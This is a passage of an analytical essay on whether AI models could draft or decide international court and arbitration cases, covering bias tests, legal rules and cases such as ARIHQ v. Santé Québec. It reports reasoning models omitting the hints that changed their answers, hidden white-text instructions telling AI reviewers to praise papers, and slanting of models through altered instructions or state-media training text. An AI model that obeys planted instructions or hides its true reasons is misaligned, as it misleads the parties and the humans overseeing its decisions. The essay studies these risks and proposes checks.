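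A party could also try the cruder tactic of hiding instructions to the AI in an exhibit. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions, some in white or tiny type, telling AI reviewers to praise them. The remedy is to convert every document to plain text before the model reads it and to show both parties exactly what it read.

### Who can alter the model

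The provider of a closed model can change it at any time, and a tribunal using it over the internet may not notice. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged that someone had changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, which then kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) cites this case and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose answers closely followed the Chinese government's preferences, as examples of direct control by a company or a regulator.

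A government that is a party to a dispute, or an ally of one, might press a provider under its jurisdiction to make a change like that. I know of no case of a government doing this to influence a judgment, but the ICC's experience shows how much pressure a government will put on a court. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that American companies may now serve the court only under an exemption or a licence. One licence covers IT and cloud services, and the broadest one expires in April 2027. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), the IT licence covers services such as email, web hosting and video calls. A model that drafts judgments might not qualify, and the US government can withdraw the licence.

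Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) raises the question of how sanctions could affect the platform through which the ICC prosecutor's office receives and analyses evidence, since Microsoft is one of its main technology partners. A court that depended on an American model for its decisions would have a bigger problem, because losing access during a case could stop the proceedings.

Governments put pressure on human judges too. The United States had sanctioned 17 people over the ICC's work before it sanctioned the court. Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026) reports that the United States added Tomoko Akane, the court's president, to its sanctions list in August 2026. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards after the United States sanctioned her for voting to allow an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American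 troops, according to Associated Press' *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*. These sanctions are public and a judge can defy them, but a provider under pressure could alter a model secretly, and the model could not refuse.

Software is less vulnerable than a judge in one respect, because a government can't pressure it with personal sanctions such as freezing a bank account. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), a court can store them and run the model on its own computers. The court can also publish a hash of the file so that anyone can confirm that the version hasn't changed.

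Other problems arise if the tribunal and the parties use the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognise text they had written and tended to rate it more highly. A party whose lawyers drafted with the tribunal's model might therefore have an advantage. If both sides used it, an argument that the model tends to miss might never reach the tribunal. The provider would also hold each side's private drafts along with the tribunal's, so an institution should require separate accounts, no data retention, and disclosure of which model each participant used.

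### Which states and languages shaped the model

A government can influence a model it has no access to by publishing large amounts of text online that developers later collect for training. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

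Waight and colleagues trained a small open model further on news articles written from government scripts to see whether such text affects a model's answers. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. They couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the study's website. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation.

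The effect extends to ongoing disputes between states. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models in 112 languages how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but less strongly in Russian (−45) than in Ukrainian (−70).

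Some of the statements concern matters on which international law favours Ukraine, so a lean towards Ukraine is not in itself a sign of bias. The gap between languages is harder to excuse, because a translation shouldn't change a court's view of the merits. The ICJ works in English and French, so this would affect it less than a tribunal that accepted evidence and argument in Russian and Ukrainian. Some of the variation may also reflect weak language skills, since a model may give more neutral answers in a language it handles poorly. The least pro-Ukrainian score, −27, was in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic.

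The developer's country seems to matter too. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models from several countries on East Asian disputes, including those between South Korea and Japan over the Dokdo or Takeshima islands and between Japan and China over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. The Korean model consistently favoured Korea, even when the question was in another language. The Chinese model generally supported China but sometimes gave the Korean or Japanese view, and the Japanese model showed no clear bias. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to a model's bias, and a worse guide than it is for ICJ judges.

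Small languages have less text available, so it is easier for one source to dominate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A tribunal that used a model to read Uyghur testimony about the Chinese state would have reason to worry about the influence of this material.

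Legal sources also cover some countries better than others. Customary international law comes from what states do and accept as binding, and rich states publish far more about their practice than poor ones. Models contain more information about American law than about English or Irish law, which is why Suttle and Lillis chose those three countries. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the quality of the advocate mattered less in the Irish cases than in the American ones. One explanation is that models are worse at recognising good arguments about law they have little information on. If so, a small state's lawyers would benefit less from arguing well.

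Sönmez (2026), in *Algorithmic Neutrality or Digital Inequality?*, sees AI in courts repeating a pattern from investor-state arbitration. Private firms in rich countries build much of the AI that courts use, and poorer states must work with standards they had no part in setting. When critics of investment arbitration complained that only investors could sue, reformers offered codes of conduct and an appeals body, which left that imbalance in place. Sönmez expects audits and impact assessments to leave the inequality in AI in place too. Her objection is a good reason for respondent states to help write the tests, but a weaker reason not to test, because without tests a state that suspected bias would have no evidence of it.

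### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Posner's first obstacle to AI judges is that a model writes plausible legal arguments but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions" (quoted by the University of Chicago Law School). Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but the reasoning it writes before answering never mentions the hint, that reasoning has left out what changed its answer.

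Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Less obvious influences can also go unmentioned. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed the answers but not the stated reasons.

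Other results are more reassuring. According to the review in *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than models without that training, though they can still leave out key factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also a 2026 finding that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

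If that holds for legal work, a model's reasons will be most trustworthy for a calculation of lost profits, which it can hardly do without the intermediate steps, and least trustworthy on a close evaluative question such as genocidal intent, where it could settle on a result early and then write a fluent defence of it. The award is even weaker evidence of how the model reached its result, since a model can write a persuasive award for either side. An institution should therefore keep the model's working as well as the award.

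Human judges, too, often write their reasons after reaching a decision. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' votes tracked the defendant's character, but they did not mention it in their written reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position when explaining the choice.

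How much this reply helps the case for AI depends on the purpose of giving reasons. If the purpose is to show that the law can support the result, which is roughly what the legal duty to give reasons requires, a reader can check the reasons without knowing what caused the decision. Hidden motives then don't matter, whether they are a human's or a model's. If the purpose is to help a party detect bias, neither a human's reasons nor a model's are reliable, and the party needs another method.

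AI has an advantage here because a court can run the same case through a model again. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies it should. A tribunal could also change a factor absent from the reasoning, such as the claimant's nationality. If a model is evenly split on a case, detecting a shift of size *d* in how often one side wins takes roughly 4/*d*² runs of each version, or about 100 for a shift of 20 percentage points and 400 for a shift of 10.

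### What the available checks miss

A court has several ways to check an AI decision-maker, and they work against different risks.

| Check | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, run on the court's own computers | No provider can alter or withdraw the model | Any slant from training; parties can rehearse on an exact copy |
| A panel of models from different developers | Interference by one developer; one model's quirks | Slants that the models share |
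| Published tests across languages and nationalities | Slants that the testers looked for | Slants on other questions; developers who train for the test |
| Repeated runs with the order and wording varied | Unstable results | A mistake that recurs on every run |
| Changing one fact at a time | Influences missing from the stated reasons | Influences that nobody thought to vary |

Lawyers will probably find a panel of models the most natural check, since it resembles a bench of judges. If three models each decide 10% of cases wrongly, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but still in 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Chupilkin's three models came from different companies, yet ranked countries in much the same order, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76 (1 would mean an identical ranking). The ICJ's Statute forbids two judges of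 the same nationality, and a panel of models needs a similar rule about where the models and their training data come from.

The checks can also conflict with each other. Open weights protect a court from a provider but give the parties an exact copy on which to rehearse their arguments, and in Suttle and Lillis's trials a strong advocate could sway the large open models more easily than the large closed ones. Drawing one of several open models by lot would reduce that conflict. The tribunal would have to test every model on the list beforehand, in the languages of the case, and show both governments the results before they agreed to the draw. A human would still have to decide what to do when the runs disagreed, and that person may be too ready to trust the majority.

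## The law on who may decide

An AI system could pass every check for bias and manipulation and still have no legal power to decide a case. A legal adviser should check four layers of law in order: the treaty that created the court or tribunal, the law of the place of arbitration, the rules of the institution that runs the case, and the law of the countries where the winner will try to enforce the result. Letting AI decide a case outright conflicts with explicit wording in several treaties and codes. Having AI draft the decision conflicts mainly with a judge-made principle that decision-makers may not hand the decision to someone else. Hardly any rules forbid using AI to assist a decision-maker.

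### The founding treaty

The ICJ Statute describes judges as human beings throughout, although its drafters did not have machines in mind. Under Article 2, states elect the judges from among "persons of high moral character" who are qualified for the highest judicial office in their own countries or are recognised experts in international law. No two judges may share a nationality. Each must solemnly declare in open court that he or she will act impartially and conscientiously. A judgment must name the judges who took part, and any of them may attach a separate opinion. The rules on nationality and qualifications weigh against any argument that "persons" includes legal persons such as companies, since a company has no nationality in the relevant sense and no country would appoint one to its supreme court.

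The Statute is much less restrictive about drafting and assistance, and does not regulate who writes the first draft of a judgment. The Notes and drafting committees come from a resolution that the judges adopted in 1976 and can change. Article 50 also lets the court entrust an inquiry or expert opinion to any individual or organisation it selects. The court used this power to send naval experts to Albania in *Corfu Channel*. It could commission an AI analysis of satellite images in the same way and let both parties comment on it.

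The ICSID Convention, the main treaty on investor-state arbitration, has similar wording. Article 14 requires "persons of high moral character" with recognised competence in law, commerce, industry or finance, who can be relied on to exercise independent judgment. This requirement applies to arbitrators on the official list, and Article 40 extends it to those the parties choose from outside the list. The arbitrators decide by majority vote, and those in the majority sign the award.

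If an AI system sat on an ICSID tribunal, the losing party could seek annulment under Article 52 on the ground that the tribunal was not properly constituted. If humans signed an award that AI had largely written, the more likely grounds would be a manifest excess of powers, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to state reasons. A committee of three people from ICSID's list hears these applications, and national courts have no part in them.

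The European Convention on Human Rights also requires judges of high moral character. A single judge, with help from the court's staff, makes even the simplest decision, to reject a plainly inadmissible complaint. A judge must therefore still decide admissibility, even with the automated recommendations that Helfer and Fikfak would accept.

### The law of the place of arbitration

Outside ICSID, an arbitration has a legal seat, the place whose courts can set the award aside. The parties usually choose it in their contract. In France, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to act as arbitrator. If a contract names a company as arbitrator, the company may only organise the arbitration.

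That rule appears in the part of the code on domestic arbitration. Article 1506 lists the domestic provisions that also apply to international cases, and Article 1450 is not among them. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* cites the rule as support for challenging an award that AI in effect decided, but in an international case seated in Paris the rule could serve only as an analogy. A challenger there would do better to argue that the tribunal did not carry out its mandate, or that it relied on AI-generated material that the parties had no chance to debate. Both are grounds for annulment under Article 1520.

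Some other countries make no such distinction. Dutch law allows any natural person with legal capacity to be an arbitrator, and Spanish and Portuguese law also require arbitrators to be natural persons. The Dutch rule matters because The Hague is a common seat for disputes involving states.

Elsewhere the law is less explicit. England's Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on the arbitrator's death. More than 90 states have based their statutes on the Model Law, a template from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. The Model Law refers to a "person" approached about an appointment but does not require that person to be human. Courts in those states would have to decide whether software can be an arbitrator, and a party that relied on the lack of a rule would be taking a risk.

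Courts have more experience with arbitrators who delegate work to another person than with those who delegate it to AI. In 1989 Italy's highest civil court refused to accept an award in which arbitrators with no legal training had left the legal questions to a lawyer. Dutch courts were more tolerant in the Yukos case, in which Russia challenged awards of about $50 billion to former shareholders of an oil company. Russia cited linguistic analysis suggesting that the tribunal's assistant had written large parts of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this would not invalidate them, since the arbitrators had adopted the text as their own. An arbitrator who reads, understands and adopts an AI draft can make the same argument.

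### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

The first reported judgment to set aside an award because of AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* of 22 April 2026. Osman, a company that provides accommodation and care for adults, claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority for the period between signing its contracts in August 2019 and receiving its first resident in July 2022. The authority refused in 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one nearly three years later.

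The parties had to choose a sole arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. They appointed Michel Jeanniot, who held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. In his own reasoning he cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. None of them existed, and the reference numbers of the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases.

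Osman and ARIHQ argued that the award was contrary to public policy because Quebec law forbids changing limitation periods by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an error of law is not a ground for annulment, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contractual notice requirement of this kind. Osman and ARIHQ also argued that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision-making to AI, so the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan set the award aside on that ground and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

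Most of his reasoning relies on rules that are older than AI:

- Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision.
- Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret and may not discuss the case with outsiders after the hearing, so that the award contains their opinion alone.
- Writing reasons improves a decision, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression may discover that it was wrong.

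The last of these is the strongest argument against AI drafting, because an arbitrator who receives a fluent justification for a first impression loses the chance to discover, by trying to write one, that no good justification exists.

Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, and wrote that minimal use, or use on a less significant issue, might not justify annulment. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, provided they remain responsible for the drafting. A court must weigh the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. In this case, the invented sources were the only legal authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made him reconsider.

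The judgment also lists five risks of AI in court: invented citations, no capacity for discretion or human values, bias, loss of confidentiality, and damage to public trust. Parts of this list misdescribe the technology. Sheehan wrote that computer programs follow logic designed to produce a predetermined result, which is not how an LLM works. He also wrote that whatever a user enters joins the system's database and may reach other users. That depends on the provider's terms, and it is untrue of a model that a tribunal runs on its own computers. But the rules on choice, secrecy and reasons would support the same judgment without the list.

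The evidence of delegation was weaker than the legal reasoning. The health authority argued that a court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, and inferred delegation from the fabrications. According to Mayer Brown, the arbitrator told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If that is right, the software added authorities to a decision he had already made. The invented sources prove that he did not verify his citations, but they are weaker evidence that AI decided the case.

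Sheehan's finding on the notice requirement also means that a new arbitrator could properly dismiss the claim again. The award was annulled even though its result may have been correct, so an institution cannot assume that an accurate AI draft will be safe from annulment.

This kind of evidence will become scarcer as models invent fewer sources. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* predicts that the hardest cases will involve awards with no obvious hallucinations, in which an AI summary or suggested wording has influenced the result unnoticed. A party may then be unable to discover the delegation unless the arbitrator discloses it or the institution keeps records.

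### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

An earlier American case raised the question of delegation to AI, but the court lacked jurisdiction to rule on it. In April 2025, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate (set aside) an award in favour of Valve, which runs the Steam video game store. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

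The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI in writing the award was circumstantial. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, the claimant alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, had wanted to finish before a trip, and had issued a 29-page award soon after the final briefs. The award also contained unsourced factual statements that neither side had put in evidence, such as that Roblox, a games platform popular with children, offered horror elements. A law clerk on the claimant's side asked ChatGPT about that passage, which replied that AI had probably written it. ChatGPT's answer has almost no value as proof, and a hurried human could also have written the passage.

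The legal argument was stronger because the arbitration agreement promised a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, and American courts have vacated awards when someone who was not a properly appointed arbitrator took part in the decision. In one case, a federal appeals court vacated an award because an impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell how much he had influenced the other arbitrators. A party could likewise argue that nobody can tell how much an AI draft influenced the arbitrator.

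According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the claimant's lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it mattered. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and that the claim did not reach the $75,000 needed for jurisdiction over a dispute between citizens of different states. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* lists no development after the dismissal. The case therefore provides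 no legal authority on AI, but it shows how a lawyer might frame the next challenge.

### Institutional rules and guidelines

Parties who choose an arbitral institution adopt its rules as part of their contract, and those rules bind them unless they conflict with mandatory law at the seat. However, most of what the institutions have written about AI is guidance. Gleiss Lutz quotes four examples, which share a principle but set different limits.

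The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm (2024) forbids tribunals to delegate "the decision or the reasoning leading to it" to anyone or anything. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (2024) requires that AI tools not replace an arbitrator's own analysis of the facts, law and evidence. The American Arbitration Association (2025) asks arbitrators to ensure that their decisions reflect their independent evaluation. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (2025) advises tribunals to avoid giving AI any task, including legal research, that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, this advice would rule out nearly all use of AI for research, because arbitrators do research to inform their decisions.

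The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator fits within this principle because a human arbitrator reviews and signs each award. According to Mondaq, the association's AI standards do not explain how a party would prove that an arbitrator misused AI or what the remedy would be. After an award is issued, the association's rules generally allow arbitrators to correct only clerical or computational errors, so the losing party's remaining option is to go to court.

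Guidance can become binding if the parties adopt it in their agreement. An arbitrator who then ignores it has departed from the agreed procedure, which is a ground for setting aside the award in Quebec and under the Model Law. Parties should therefore read the Chartered Institute's sentence carefully before agreeing to it. Courts can also give guidance legal force by using it as evidence of what the law requires. In ARIHQ, Sheehan cited Canadian Judicial Council guidelines for judges when he defined an arbitrator's duties.

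### Enforcement abroad

A state that belongs to ICSID must enforce the financial part of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. Its courts cannot review the award, so any objection to an AI arbitrator has to succeed at the annulment stage.

For most other awards, the winner relies on the New York Convention of 1958, which covers more than 170 states. Article V contains the only grounds on which a court may refuse to enforce a foreign award. The losing party must prove one of the first five, while the court can raise the last two itself:

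1. A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
2. A party had no proper notice or could not present its case.
3. The award decides matters outside the parties' agreement to arbitrate.
4. The composition of the tribunal or its procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had none, from the law of the seat.
5. The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it.
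6. The law of the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of the subject.
7. Enforcement would be contrary to that country's public policy.

The fourth ground fits improper delegation best. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors it, so the judgment may guide courts elsewhere. Most courts also require that the defect be substantial or have a causal link to the award. Similarly, German law allows an award to be set aside on this ground only if the breach presumably affected it, and in England the challenger must show substantial injustice. An AI-drafted award with genuine sources and sound reasons could survive these tests even if the arbitrator had delegated too much, because the loser would struggle to show that the result might have been different.

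If no human decided the case, a court must also consider whether the document is an arbitral award, a term the New York Convention does not define. Article I covers awards made by arbitrators appointed for each case and by "permanent arbitral bodies". A supporter of AI arbitration might argue that a standing AI service is such a body, but the drafters were thinking of institutions staffed by people. A court that rejected the argument could refuse enforcement without relying on the grounds for refusal in Article V.

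### What it would take to change the texts

| Text | Wording that stands in the way | What an amendment would take |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ Statute | "Persons of high moral character" with a nationality | Two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193) voting in the General Assembly, then ratification by 129, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |
| ICSID Convention | "Persons of high moral character" who vote and sign | Two-thirds of the Administrative Council, where each member state has one vote, then ratification by every member |
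| European Convention on Human Rights | Judges "of high moral character" | In practice, a protocol that all 46 member states ratify |
| New York Convention | No explicit requirement, but refers to "arbitrators" | No amendment procedure; a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it |
| French rule on domestic arbitrators | "Natural person" | A government decree |
| An institution's arbitration rules | Varies | A decision by the institution |

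The thresholds for amending the treaties are very hard to meet. UN members have amended their Charter only three times, most recently in the 1970s, and have never amended the ICJ Statute. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States could each block a change alone. Any of the nearly 160 members of the ICSID Convention could block an amendment to it, and it has never been amended. Russia's refusal to ratify a protocol reforming the European Court of Human Rights delayed it from 2004 to 2010, though the protocol only simplified how human judges handle cases.

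States have some ways around these thresholds. ICSID's members can amend its procedural rules by a two-thirds vote, as they did in 2022, although the rules cannot override the convention. General treaty law lets a group of states modify a treaty among themselves if the change does not affect the others, but the others would not have to enforce the resulting awards. States could also agree on how to read the New York Convention. In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended a flexible reading of the convention's requirement that arbitration agreements be in writing, because an amendment was impractical. A similar recommendation could treat AI decisions as awards, but national courts would be free to ignore it.

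### Rules written for AI

Few governments have passed binding legislation on AI in adjudication. Most rules that address it directly are policies, instructions to judges or drafts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Position on AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but the main duties for this use start on 2 December 2027 | Heavy conditions; no express ban |
| UK judiciary's position statement (October 2026) | Policy for the courts | AI may support judges but must not determine outcomes |
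| India's draft regulations (June 2026) | Draft with no legal force | Not yet settled |
| Morocco's circular (30 November 2026) | Official instruction to judges | Research and preparation only |
| Arbitration guidelines | Guidance, unless the parties adopt them | No delegation of the decision |

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Similar use in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, is also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The people who supervise the system must be able to override it and must stay alert to automation bias. Tools for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk.

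The Act's preamble goes further, stating that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". But a preamble only helps courts interpret the articles, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include AI judges. Even so, a system that decided cases alone would be hard to reconcile with the oversight duty.

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027. From then on, an arbitrator in Paris or Vienna who uses such a system professionally will have duties as its user. The ICJ also sits in the EU, but its immunities as a UN body would in practice keep the Act from binding it.

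The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, describes the British approach as "cautious but positive". It is a guide for the senior judges and officials who choose and test AI tools for the courts. Its main restriction, Legal Cheek reports, is that AI may not decide who wins a case or replace the judge's own "reasoning, analysis or discretion". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A steering group led by Sir Colin Birss, the judge in charge of AI, controls every pilot. In 2023, Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, on a point he already knew the answer to.

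The judges could rewrite this policy without asking Parliament, but Parliament would still have to act before anyone other than a judge could give a court's judgment. Birss is about to succeed Vos, who expects AI to decide some cases eventually.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) describes a shift in India from experiments by individual institutions towards a national framework. The draft regulations do not bind judges until a competent authority adopts them. Some Indian judges already have stricter rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala forbade the state's district judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments, and judges who break this rule can face disciplinary action.

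Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary sent circular 26/49 to all judges on 30 November 2026. According to iAfrica, judges may use commercial AI tools to search for law, summarise and translate, but must check every reference against official sources and keep protected documents off insecure platforms. Le360's *Le Conseil supérieur du pouvoir judiciaire encadre l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a ban on using AI output to assess facts or responsibility. The research rules are meant to last only until the council has built its own AI system on official legal data, so the restriction on commercial tools is partly a judgment about their reliability. The council presents the judge's responsibility for the decision as permanent.

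These national rules do not directly govern international tribunals. But courts in these countries may have to enforce a tribunal's award, and a strict rule for their own judges could shape their view of public policy.

### What consent can cure

Much of the objection to AI in commercial arbitration disappears if both parties agree to its use. The ARIHQ judgment relies heavily on the parties' right to the arbitrator they chose, and parties who knowingly chose AI drafting would have received what they agreed to. The fourth ground in the New York Convention also gives the parties' agreement priority over the law of the seat.

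Consent has to match what the tribunal does. A clause that allows "AI tools" does not clearly allow an arbitrator to sign a draft unread. A safer clause would name the system and its version, list its tasks, and specify what the human arbitrator must do personally and where confidential data may go. Under England's Arbitration Act, a party that takes part without objecting cannot later rely on a defect it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown points out that this rule cannot apply when invented authorities first appear in the award.

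Consent is a much less reliable basis for full delegation. The parties can avoid the French, Dutch or Spanish rule by choosing another seat, but they cannot waive public policy in the countries where the loser has assets. The winner might discover only after a long case that a court refuses to treat the output as an award.

The parties could avoid arbitration law by agreeing in a contract to be bound by the AI system's answer, much as companies agree to accept an expert's valuation. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not rely on the New York Convention. Parties already before a human tribunal could instead settle for the AI system's figure and ask the tribunal to record the settlement as an award, which the Model Law allows. The tribunal may object, so a human would still have some control.

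In an ICSID case, the parties can agree on the number of arbitrators and how to appoint them. They can also set aside the limits on nationality if they agree on every arbitrator. The convention makes no such exception to the requirement of high moral character and independent judgment, so a party that had agreed to an AI arbitrator could still seek annulment if it lost. An investor and a state that both wanted an AI arbitrator would be safer outside ICSID, with a carefully chosen seat. The state would have to give new consent, because a government that offered arbitration in a 1990s treaty was offering arbitration by people.

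States can give the ICJ jurisdiction by consent, but they cannot change its Statute that way. In 1929 France and Switzerland asked the ICJ's predecessor to tell them informally, before it gave judgment on a border dispute, how its deliberations had gone. The court answered that it could not depart from its Statute at the request of the parties. The ICJ would give the same answer to two states that asked it to let an AI system decide their case.

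States that want an AI system to decide their dispute would have much more freedom outside the ICJ. Article 95 of the UN Charter lets states take their disputes to other tribunals, and general international law has no rule that an arbitrator must be human. Two governments could sign a treaty to accept whatever maritime boundary an AI system drew, and the treaty itself would oblige them to respect the line. No national court could set the result aside. But the treaty could not bind a third state or override fundamental rules such as the ban on genocide, and some constitutions would require parliament to vote on it.

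Individuals have the least freedom to accept an AI judge. A person who complains to the European Court of Human Rights cannot choose one, because the Convention requires judges to decide. EU data protection law generally protects individuals from purely automated decisions with legal effects. They can explicitly consent to such decisions, but may still demand human intervention and contest the result. Companies and states have no such right, so a clause that binds a mining company to an AI decision might not bind an individual.

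## Human review of AI drafts

Most institutions that let AI draft decisions avoid these legal problems by having a person review and sign the result. The signature may satisfy the treaty or statute, but it doesn't show whether the arbitrator worked through the file and rejected half the draft or only skimmed the draft.

An institution could run an experiment on finished cases to measure how much AI drafts influence arbitrators' decisions. Half the arbitrators would get the file with an AI draft that favours the claimant, and the other half would get the same file with an equally polished draft that favours the respondent. The more the arbitrators follow the drafts, the larger the gap will be between the claimant's win rates in the two groups. A gap of 0 percentage points would mean that the draft has no influence on the result, and a gap of 100 would mean that the arbitrators always follow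 it. Like the experiments on judges, this test needs no agreed right answer. Roughly 200 reviews, for example 20 arbitrators with ten cases each, should be enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

No arbitral institution appears to have published such a test. For now, the best evidence comes from institutions' procedures and from experiments in other professions.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association and its international arm, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, built their AI Arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. They trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's web page, and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe how a case proceeds:

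1. **Opt-in.** Both parties must agree to use the system, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. A contract that merely adopts the association's rules does not count as agreement.
2. **Upload.** The claimant submits its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities. The AI writes a description of each, which the claimant can edit. The respondent then files its own case, and further replies may follow.
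3. **Appointment.** The association assigns a human arbitrator after a check for conflicts of interest, and either party may object.
4. **Case summary.** The AI summarises the claims, positions and key issues and draws up a timeline. The parties check this summary and comment on it.
5. **Analysis.** The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments and edits the list of issues. The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback.
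6. **Draft award.** The AI drafts a proposed award.
7. **Revision.** The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

The parties see the AI's summary of their case, and they have the knowledge and the incentive to correct it, so the process should catch factual mistakes fairly well. They never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator checks the legal reasoning and the result. The arbitrator has real influence when editing the list of issues, because the way a tribunal frames a question often determines the answer. But none of the published steps requires the arbitrator to record a view on who should win before reading the AI's analysis.

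The association began with the easiest cases, two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. In May 2026 the limit was $25,000 per claim. A claim that small cannot cover the cost of many hours of an arbitrator's time, and the law firm HSF Kramer asks how arbitrators can check the AI's output without losing the time it is supposed to save.

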